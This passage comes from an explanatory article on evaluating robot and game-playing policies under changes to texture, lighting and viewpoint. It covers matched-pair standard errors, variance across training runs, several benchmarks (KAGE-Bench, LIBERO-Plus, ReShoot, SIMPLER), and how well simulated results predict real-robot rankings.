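√((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 100) = 0.060, or 6.0 points.

Matching reduces the error because a difficult starting position tends to be difficult with either mug. Without matching, the tester would need about 137 episodes in each version to reach the same precision.

The 70 pairs with equal outcomes contain no evidence about which version is harder. If the texture made no difference, the other 30 would split like coin tosses, and the chance that 25 or more of them would succeed only in the original would be about 1 in 6,000. The 5 episodes that succeeded only with stripes are not evidence that stripes sometimes help, because rerunning the original version might turn as many failures into successes.

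The two success rates alone do not determine the matched standard error. Rates of 85% and 65% could also come from 65 successes in both versions and 20 in the original only, which would give a standard error of 4.0 points. Or they could come from 50 in both, 35 in the original only and 15 in the variant only, which would give 6.8 points. Testers should therefore publish all four counts.

Jiang and colleagues found that this omission matters when researchers compare policies. From the published averages, they could prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claims of a new best score on LIBERO. On RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed robot benchmark, the figure was 73.7%, partly because its scores are further apart. Their test calculates the variance within each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks do not inflate the error.

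Reusing the original episodes creates another problem. Chen and colleagues compare each model's results on the same 200 undisturbed episodes with its results under all 66 combinations of disturbance and strength. If a model was lucky in those 200 episodes, all 66 of its measured gaps are too large, and running more disturbed episodes would not correct this.

### Why more episodes do not replace more training runs

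The standard error of 5.1 points applies to one trained policy. A second policy, trained in the same way from a different seed, may have a different gap, just as retrained maze agents preferred different colours and shapes. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gap between training runs, and let σ² be the variance for matched pairs, 0.26 in the example. With m training runs and n matched pairs per run, the standard error of the average gap is

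√( τ²/m + σ²/(m × n) ).

More episodes shrink only the second term. If τ is 20 points, the errors are as follows.

| Training runs | Matched pairs per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.6 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 points |

Spreading the same 100 pairs over ten runs cuts the error by more than half, while running a hundred times as many episodes with one policy barely changes it.

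Testing one trained policy is enough if the question concerns only that policy, for example before a company installs it in a warehouse. Chen and colleagues tested one trained version of each of seven models, using five seeds that varied the episodes but not the training. Their results describe those seven policies and are weaker evidence about the methods that produced them.

KAGE-Bench shows how much training runs can differ. Nine of its comparisons start with the same kind of agent trained in a game without filters, with ten training runs each. The nine sets of runs should have similar success rates in that unfiltered game, but their averages range from 0.60 to 1.00. Each run has 128 test episodes per checkpoint, or 1,280 across the ten runs, so chance in the episodes would produce a standard error of at most 0.014, too small to explain that range.

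The published standard errors suggest that most agents either learned the game almost perfectly or did not learn it at all. One common result in the tables is an average of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is what ten agents would produce if nine always succeeded and one never did. With seven successful agents and three failures, the average would be 0.70 and the standard error 0.15, which is also common in the tables.

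Agents that never learned the game make the absolute gap smaller. When the character changed from a teal circle to a teal line, average success fell from 0.70 to 0.49, a gap of 21 points. If three of the ten agents failed in both versions, the other seven lost 30 points on average. The relative gap is 30% with or without those three agents, which is an advantage of that measure here.

The tester should also calculate the gap for each agent before averaging, because the same ten agents played both versions. The published errors for the teal line are 15 points in the original and 11 points in the variant. Treating the two averages as unrelated gives the gap an error of 19 points. If seven agents each lost 30 points and three lost nothing, calculating the gap for each agent would give an error of about 5 points.

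### The six kinds of change in KAGE-Bench

For each of KAGE-Bench's 34 pairs of settings, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents for 25 million steps each and tested them periodically in both settings. They group the pairs into six axes, or kinds of change. Three of these axes are "effects" (coloured or white point lights), "filters" (changes to the whole picture) and "layout" (the colour of the platforms).

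| Axis | Pairs | Success, original / variant | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 / 0.11 | 72 points | 86.8% | 12% |
| Effects | 3 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 66 points | 80.5% | 21% |
| Layout | 1 | 0.86 / 0.32 | 54 points | 62.8% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 / 0.42 | 48 points | 53.3% | 30% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 / 0.56 | 25 points | 30.9% | 4% |
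| Character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 / 0.60 | 16 points | 21.1% | 2% |

Since only the renderer changes within a pair, the theorem on induced state policies guarantees that appearance caused these gaps, apart from chance.

The average for backgrounds describes none of the ten pairs well. In five pairs, agents trained on plain black, and their success fell from 0.91 to 0.03 on average. In the other five, agents trained on several colours or on pictures, and their success fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. The change from black to purple is in the first group and has a relative gap of 92.2%. Success did not drop for agents trained on three background pictures and tested on a new one (0.77 to 0.78).

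Much of the benefit of training on three pictures may come from training on a picture at all, rather than from their variety. Even one picture contains many colours and edges that plain black lacks, and agents trained on just one lost only 9.6% of their success on a new picture.

Two other pairs allow a better comparison because they share test backgrounds of purple, lime and indigo. On these backgrounds, agents trained on black lost 98.9% of their success, and agents trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8%. This is good evidence that the training backgrounds matter, but it does not isolate the effect of using more of them, since training on a single bright colour might also have prepared the agents better than training on black.

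### Agents that keep moving but do not finish

The last column of the table of axes shows that agents often covered nearly their usual distance in the variant but failed the task. With colour removed from the image, they covered 87% of their usual distance but almost never succeeded. With random colour changes at every step, they travelled 421 units, compared with 407 in the original, but their success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.07.

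The definition of success explains part of this. An episode lasts 500 steps, the character moves about one unit per step, and success requires 490 units, so an agent that loses more than about ten steps at an obstacle fails even if it plays well for the rest of the episode. Adding one indigo circle to the screen as a distractor reduced the success rate from 0.99 to 0.57. The average distance fell only from 498.5 to 479.2, so a lower threshold would have made the same behaviour look much more robust.

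Distance can also make a policy look better than it is, because running to the right takes little skill. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a blind policy that runs right and jumps at every step. It succeeded 59% of the time, while a policy that pressed buttons at random never did. In 25 of the 34 variants, the trained agents had a lower average success rate than the blind policy, although some of those averages include agents that had never learned the game.

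A success rate of 55% in a variant is therefore weak evidence that an agent still uses the image. The return is more informative, because each jump lowers it by 10 points. The blind policy averaged −5,000, far below what the trained agents scored even on purple. Subtracting a random player's score, as Blüml and colleagues do for Atari games, would not have revealed the problem, since the random policy scored zero. Testers should also try a few simple blind policies.

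### How the benchmark's choices affect its results

Cherepanov and colleagues picked the pairs using the same kind of agent as in the main experiment, so they call the pairs a reference subset and warn against treating the order of the axes as universal.

The choice of pairs also affects comparisons with other methods. Cherepanov and colleagues tested the agent trained with coloured rectangles on the eight hardest pairs, and it beat the standard agent on seven. But the standard agent had scored between 0.01 and 0.06 on those seven, so another agent had little room to do worse. On the eighth, which had red platforms instead of cyan, the standard agent scored 0.32 and the new one only 0.04. A fairer comparison would also include pairs chosen because they are hard for the new method.

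The layout axis consists of that one change from cyan to red, and another pair of colours might give a very different result. The summary table lists a standard error of 0.00 for the layout success rates only because it calculates errors from the spread between pairs, and a single pair has no spread. The standard errors across training runs are 0.10 in the original and 0.08 in the variant.

Cherepanov and colleagues report each training run's best score in the original and its best score in the variant, which can come from different checkpoints. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time in the original and 50% in the variant early in training, then 100% and 10% later. The reported rates would be 100% and 50%, a gap of 50 points, even though the actual gap was 10 points at the first checkpoint and 90 at the second.

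They chose each run's best checkpoint in the variant because performance there may peak at a different time in each run. This gives an upper estimate, which is reasonable for finding out whether training could close a gap in principle. A developer without access to the variant could not pick that checkpoint, though, and would usually get a worse result.

Taking the best value also inflates the measured success rate by chance. The settings imply about five checkpoints per run. If an agent's true success rate in the variant is 50% at every checkpoint, each measured rate has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the best of the five averages about 55%. If the agent always succeeds in the original, its rate there can't be inflated, so the measured gap is smaller than the true gap.

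A further experiment trained agents on a black background and tested them on mixtures of two to five background colours, starting with black and white and adding one colour at a time. Each colour appeared in an equal share of the episodes. If an agent always succeeds on black and always fails on every other colour, its success rate with k colours is 1/k, or 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% for two to five colours. This rate falls gradually as colours are added, even though the agent fails completely on the first new colour.

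The average success rate on the new colours alone is

(k × M − P₀) / (k − 1),

where M is the success rate on the mixture and P₀ the rate on black. With P₀ = 1, a rate of 40% on four colours means 20% on the three new ones. It is simpler to leave the training background out of the test or to report each colour separately.

### When a stronger change raises success

Some benchmarks apply each change at several strengths to see how quickly performance declines. LIBERO-MOR uses three levels, with 200 episodes per model at each. Success often rose at the next, stronger level, sometimes by only one or two episodes but sometimes by many more. The table shows success rates when the testers added objects that the robot should ignore.

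| Model | No added objects | 1 object | 3 objects | 5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 88.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

π0.5 scored 17.5 points higher with five objects than with one, a difference of about five times its standard error even without matching. Six of the seven models did better with five objects, so chance is a poor explanation.

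Chen and colleagues attribute small reversals to chance, peculiarities of individual tasks, or disturbances that happen to help. They also note that a stronger disturbance can lead the robot into different situations. They recommend comparing the matched episodes to find out which explanation is right, but they have not identified the cause of this reversal.

Other results raise doubts about the undisturbed reference. π0.5 had a success rate of 97.0% without disturbance, but 74.0%, 75.0% and 74.5% under three strengths of brightness change. Light image compression, at JPEG quality 90, also reduced it to 74.5%. If disturbances lower the success rate by over 20 points but their strength hardly matters, the disturbed and undisturbed runs may also differ in some other way.

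A tester can check for this by running the disturbance code with its strength set to zero. In a texture test, this means replacing the mug's plain red surface with an identical one. The success rate should stay the same, apart from chance variation. If it drops by more than chance would explain, the replacement procedure has changed something besides the mug's appearance.

The settings of a texture variant don't reliably measure its difficulty. Blending a pattern into the image at 80% strength changes the image more than blending it at 40%, but it may also make the object stand out better from the table.

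### Testing many scene factors together

A separate gap for every texture, light and camera position soon becomes hard to read. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark for policies trained on real robots, use a different method. They vary the scene and record which episodes succeed. A neural network then estimates how the scene settings are distributed among the successful episodes. By Bayes' rule,

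p(setting | success) ∝ p(success | setting) × p(setting).

If the test uses all settings equally often, the result at each setting is proportional to the success rate there. A sharp peak at the usual camera position means the policy needs the camera to be there, while a flat curve means the position matters little. The network can handle continuous settings, such as distance, together with categories, such as textures.

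For example, suppose a tester uses five textures equally often, and a policy succeeds 90% of the time on four and 40% on the fifth. Each of the four accounts for 22.5% of the successes, and the fifth accounts for 10%. Success rates of 9% and 4% would give the same shares. A policy that succeeds in 1% of episodes on every texture would have equal shares and look insensitive to texture. The shares, like the absolute gap, need to be reported with the success rates.

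Yang and colleagues applied the method to camera and object positions in two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and doing the same with a banana and a cube. Successes clustered tightly around the wrist camera's usual position, while the external camera could move further without causing failure. Their measure of camera displacement adds metres to radians, so a turn of about 6 degrees counts as much as a shift of 10 cm. The curve therefore does not show whether turning or shifting the wrist camera caused the failures.

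For textures, they report only success rates. The table compares these with some of the other changes.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background texture | 85.0% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60.0% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved, 20 cm range | 95.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| External camera moved | 85.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Dim light | 90.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
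| Overexposed image | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

All three policies did worse with the wrist camera moved than with new textures. Yang and colleagues conclude that textures reduced performance by less than 5%, but the table has no success rates for the unchanged scene. If π0.5 succeeds as often in that scene as it does with moved objects or an overexposed image, new textures lowered its success rate by 8 to 15 points. Yang and colleagues also describe the models as robust to lighting. The results support this for π0.5 but not for π0, whose success rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the light.

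Small samples add to the uncertainty. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates in an appendix that the 95% confidence interval for a success rate near 50% extends about 30 points in each direction with 10 episodes, and about 10 points with 100. The gap between two variants combines the errors of both success rates, so with 100 unmatched episodes per variant, its interval would extend about 14 points in each direction, far too wide to detect a texture effect of 5 points.

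## What texture tests predict about other conditions

Even a precise measurement of a texture gap covers only the textures, tasks and simulator in the test. A robot's owner usually wants to know whether it will cope with a different tablecloth, a bumped camera or a real kitchen. Predicting each of these from a texture test requires a separate assumption, and some of these assumptions have much better support than others.

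### From tested textures to new ones

Results on some textures predict results on others only if the new textures resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the policy. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of RT-1, a policy trained on real robot data, on a real robot with new table surfaces. Performance fell by 4% on average with plain colours and by 25% with patterns. Someone who tested only plain colours would have underestimated the effect of patterns.

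Training on varied textures can make a policy more robust while making a texture test less informative. Suppose a policy trained on many plain colours and wood grains succeeds 95% of the time on such surfaces, but only 50% of the time on printed patterns. A test on other plain colours and wood grains would show no gap, even if none of them appeared in training. In homes where 30% of surfaces have printed patterns and the rest are plain or wood-grained, the policy would succeed in 81.5% of episodes (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%).

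*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) generates new appearances from existing recordings. A vision-language model describes a recorded demonstration and changes one attribute in the description, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator then redraws both camera views to match, guided by outlines extracted from every original frame. The instruction changes to name the new colour, but the recorded movements stay the same. One demonstration can therefore supply many training episodes without more time on the robot.

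In simulation, the researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on recorded episodes, redrawn episodes and an equal mixture of the two, using the same number of training steps. Success rates on the standard LIBERO tasks were 96.9%, 77.0% and 96.5%, respectively. On 2,395 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus, they were 82.3%, 64.3% and 85.5%, so redrawn episodes helped only alongside recorded ones. The mixture gained 7 points on tasks with new background textures. Those textures come from the benchmark's own collection, not from the video generator, so this is fairly good evidence that the mixture improves performance on new textures, though it comes from one trained policy per condition.

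The tests on physical robots related differently to the training data. Robot A learned to put a red cube on a tray from 43 demonstrations, each redrawn once with a blue cube. Robot B learned four placement tasks from 100 demonstrations with black objects, each redrawn seven times in red, blue, green, white and other colours.

| Test | Recordings only | Redrawn episodes added |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A: red cube | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
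| Robot A: blue cube, with a red one beside it | 0 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Robot B: black objects | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Robot B: recoloured objects | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The improvements with new colours are far too large to be chance, and they show that practice on generated colours carries over to real objects. But the redrawn episodes already included the test colours, so only the policy trained on those episodes had seen them before. The agents in CrafterOODapp similarly differed in what they had seen during training. The result does not show how the policy trained on redrawn episodes would handle a striped cup. Leaving green out of those episodes and then testing on green would show how it handles a colour it has never seen.

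Random colour shifts in the training images, a simpler method, might also have produced some of the gain. They would be a natural control for Robot B, since colour makes no difference to its tasks. Kim and colleagues did not run this comparison, because they consider such shifts a much narrower kind of variation. Robot A needed more than colour shifts, since it also had to connect the word "blue" with the blue cube.

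In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks under one appearance, then tested the robot with new tablecloths, brighter or dimmer light, or objects in new colours. Their policy first learns to predict which pixels in future images will belong to the arm and to each object. These predictions keep outlines but leave out texture. At test time the policy works from ordinary camera images. They trained two other policies, π0 and GE-ACT, on the same demonstrations. GE-ACT learns by predicting complete images. Each success rate below comes from 80 real trials, with retained performance in brackets.

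| Policy | Original | New tablecloth | New light | New object colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-ACT | 23.8% | 3.8% (16%) | 18.8% (79%) | 15.0% (63%) |
| π0 | 38.8% | 13.8% (35%) | 17.5% (45%) | 26.3% (68%) |
| Mask World Model | 67.5% | 27.5% (41%) | 56.3% (83%) | 42.5% (63%) |

Mask World Model succeeded most often in every condition. It also kept the largest share of its success with new tablecloths and new light, although a new tablecloth still lowered its success rate by 40 points. With recoloured objects it kept no larger a share than the others, so its higher success rate there comes from being better at the tasks to begin with. The comparison is also between whole systems, since only Mask World Model learned from labelled outlines and the networks differ in other ways.

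An earlier study, *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, gives some independent support for the value of outlines. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) trained policies in simulation on top of 15 pre-trained image networks and changed the textures, the lighting and the surrounding objects. Among vision transformers, a common type of image network, the better predictor of success after these changes was how closely the network's attention matched the outlines of objects. Neither success in the original scenes nor shape bias in cue-conflict tests predicted it.

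Testers can also separate the training scenes from the test scenes more strictly. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026) trained an image network for a wheeled robot on warehouse scenes that had the same geometry but looked different. They then trained the policy in a photo studio and tested it in other places, including a carpentry shop and a city street, where it did better than policies built on several other image networks. These places differ in layout as well as appearance, so the test measured transfer to new surroundings in general, not to new textures alone.

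### From textures to other changes

A texture test predicts how a policy will perform with a moved camera only if the same weakness causes both failures. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a new texture leaves each object where it was in the image, while a moved camera shifts them all. If the arm starts in a new pose, the policy also has to produce a different movement.

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues changed seven things separately: the object layout, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the image noise. The table shows success rates in percent for three of these changes.

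| Model | Original | Background textures | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups | 97.6 | 83.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 50.5 | 4.0 | 41.1 |
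| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 30.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 90.4 | 58.3 | 36.7 |

Texture strangeness and camera movement have no common scale, so smaller camera shifts might have done less harm than the textures. Comparing the models' rankings within each column avoids this problem. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For these ten models, it is 0.66 between textures and camera viewpoint, and 0.55 between textures and starting pose. Models that handle new textures well tend to handle the other changes better too, but with many exceptions. Four of the models are versions of OpenVLA, so the ten rows are not fully independent evidence.

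Success on new textures can be a poor predictor of success from a new viewpoint. Without its wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT has almost the same success rate on new textures, but its success rate from a new viewpoint is 43 percentage points lower. The viewpoint test moves the external camera, so a policy with a wrist camera still has one familiar view. UniVLA succeeds on 80.0% of tasks with new textures and 4.3% with a new viewpoint, while π0-FAST does about equally well on both.

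The wrist camera may also explain some of the success with new lighting and textures. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external view with a black image, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. When they blacked out both views, success was close to zero. A new texture that appears mainly in the external view may therefore have little effect on a policy that can complete tasks without that view.

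A policy's performance can also stay stable under a change because the policy ignores the input that changed. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 81.5% of tasks with reworded instructions, but when the researchers removed the instruction altogether, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. LIBERO-PRO found something similar with random letters. Success with reworded instructions is therefore poor evidence that a policy understands language. The model did need instructions for longer tasks, where removing them caused a clear drop.

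Training on varied appearances can help with other kinds of change. In the ReShoot experiment, adding redrawn episodes raised success by 22.5 points with new camera viewpoints and by 12.1 points with noisy images, compared with 7 points for new textures. The redrawing was not meant to change viewpoint or noise. Kim and colleagues think the policy learned to rely on the structure of the scene, because the generator changed the look of the whole image even when the description changed only one object. The gains for viewpoint and noise may also be larger because OpenVLA-OFT already handles new textures well, which leaves less room for improvement there. Success with reworded instructions fell after the same training.

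Xie and colleagues found that training on randomly cropped images, which shifts objects in the picture, also improved performance with new table textures. A training method may therefore improve several kinds of robustness at once, even though an existing model's texture score does little to predict how it will handle a new viewpoint.

Some changes make the task itself longer or more complex. In *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation*, Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with new lighting, clutter or objects mostly measure interpolation within known conditions. They propose testing policies on progressively harder versions of a task, based on tests that give language models longer sequences or higher numbers to count. Policies that seemed to cope with distractors and similar changes failed these tests.

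For example, suppose we train a robot to stack two blocks and then ask it to stack eight. We should expect some drop in its success rate, as with a longer series of cliffs in the earlier example. If the robot places each block correctly with probability 0.9, it completes two placements 81% of the time and eight placements 43% of the time. A success rate well below 43% would suggest that the policy had not learned a procedure it could repeat. A texture test cannot detect this, because the robot still stacks only two blocks.

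Macaluso and colleagues consider these failures separate from the problems that more data and larger models solve. Their results show that current methods fail, but they are weaker evidence about what more varied training could achieve. ReShoot's gains on camera viewpoints show that the benefits of training data can be hard to predict.

### From simulation to physical robots

A simulated texture test predicts behaviour on a real robot if the simulated change affects the policy in the same way as the real one. The match must be close enough to get the overall difficulty right if the test is used to predict a success rate. A test used only to predict which of two policies is better can get the difficulty wrong, as long as it ranks them correctly.

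Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robots. They adjusted the simulated motors until recorded actions moved the arm as they had in reality. They placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm. To measure how well the simulator preserves the real ranking of policies, they introduced the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they compare it with every policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success. They then average these differences across all policies.

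Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the last two, the violation is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.03. If it swaps the first two, the violation is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) / 3 = 0.20. An ordinary rank correlation gives both swaps the same score.

Across three kinds of task and six policies, SIMPLER's matched scenes had an average violation of 0.056 and an average correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real success rates. SIMPLER also tested averaging each policy's results over many scenes with randomised appearances, which made the predictions worse, with a violation of 0.143 and a correlation of 0.78. Some policies are more sensitive than others to an unrealistic look, so a large collection of textures does not make up for a poor match to the real scene.

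SIMPLER also predicted the effects of particular changes. With two versions of RT-1, new table textures and camera positions hurt performance considerably both in simulation and on the real robot, while new lighting and distractors had little effect. The simulator also reproduced the contrast between table types, with losses of 24% for patterned tables and 2% for plain ones.

Li and colleagues used gift paper to test a prediction from their simulator on a real robot arm. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never picked up a can when the arm had its standard simulated texture, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the textures copied from the real arm. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive. This is a good test because neither policy had needed to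 cope with a patterned arm before. But it compares only two policies on one task, and a random guess about which was more sensitive would have been right half the time.

Later studies repeated more of these visual changes on real robots. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested an ACT policy on five real tasks under seven conditions, including new colours for the object, table and background, with 20 trials for each combination of task and condition. Simulated success rates explained only about half of the variation in real ones (R² = 0.49). On the best-fitting line, a real success rate of 20% corresponded to about 32% in simulation, and 80% to about 84%.

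Relative losses carried over better. Morgan and colleagues found that retained performance in simulation and in reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. Chance explains part of this difference, since a success rate from 20 trials has a standard error of up to 11 points. The difference still matters for robust policies. Visual changes in the simulated benchmark reduced π0.5's performance by only 8% to 10% on average, so a single loss of that size could easily fail to appear on a real robot. The real tests also used new colours but no patterns, which had caused most of RT-1's losses.

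Video generators can also create variants. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team edited photographs of a scene to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to handle. A video model then generated what the cameras would show as the policy moved the arm. The team also rebuilt the edited scenes with real props, whereas the builders of navdream used only generated images for their new weather.

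For the team's best policy, the generated videos correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm, a new cloth more, and a new object to handle the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across these conditions. The videos also predicted fairly well how five versions of the policy would compare when the cloth or the toys changed. With new objects, all five did badly, which made them hard to rank. The predicted success rates were generally too low.

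That order of difficulty may not hold for other robots. In the real-world trials of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), distractors did the most harm and lighting the least. A developer therefore can't assume that a change that hardly affected one policy will be harmless to another.

### Where the order of policies carries over

Many more studies compare overall success in simulation and reality without checking textures in particular. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) matched nearly 800 real and simulated episodes across three models, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Task progress in simulation correlated strongly with task progress in reality, and both ranked the models in largely the same order. This is good evidence that simulation predicts real performance under the changes in the study, but *REALM*'s full set of 15 kinds of change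 does not include new surface textures.

Simulated and real results usually agree best on simple tasks. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), their correlation was 0.96 for picking up objects, while the results for opening and closing things were less certain because there were fewer real trials. *X2Real* (2026) found that one policy's simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, but 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. The policy did poorly on those three in simulation. In such tasks, a small error in the simulated contact between objects can decide the outcome.

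The number of policies also matters. Four policies ranked in exactly the same order in *RoboLab* as in RoboArena, a system for real-world tests, but a random order would match about 4% of the time, since there are only 24 possible orders. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.97 between real results and those from a video model.

Success rates carry over much less reliably than rankings. In *SO-101 Bench*, every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 points. Of the paired episodes with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved more easily. The policy GR00T put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes and 3 of 9 real ones.

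Since DeepMind's video model made policies look worse than they were, no single correction would work for all simulators. The error can also depend on the policy. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to a policy's actions and found that its video model greatly overestimated how often the noisy versions would succeed in the LIBERO simulator, although it still ranked them correctly.

Even a perfect ranking of success rates does not guarantee a correct ranking of texture gaps. Take two policies with these success rates:

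| | Real: original / variant | Real gap | Simulated: original / variant | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% / 72% | 18 points | 95% / 91% | 4 points |
| Policy B | 70% / 65% | 5 points | 80% / 70% | 10 points |

The simulator correctly ranks policy A above policy B with both textures, but it makes policy B look more sensitive to texture when policy A is actually the more sensitive one. A developer can rely on this simulator to choose the policy with the higher success rate, but needs real trials with both textures to learn which policy is more sensitive to texture.

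Those trials can also show whether the robot fails in the same way in simulation and in reality. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark of safe robot behaviour, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.91. One policy opened a drawer only after knocking over the object in front of it, both in simulation and on the real robot. In *X2Real*, by contrast, the policy moved a bowl and spoon successfully in most simulated episodes and all real ones, but it did so in different ways, which the similar success rates alone would not have shown.
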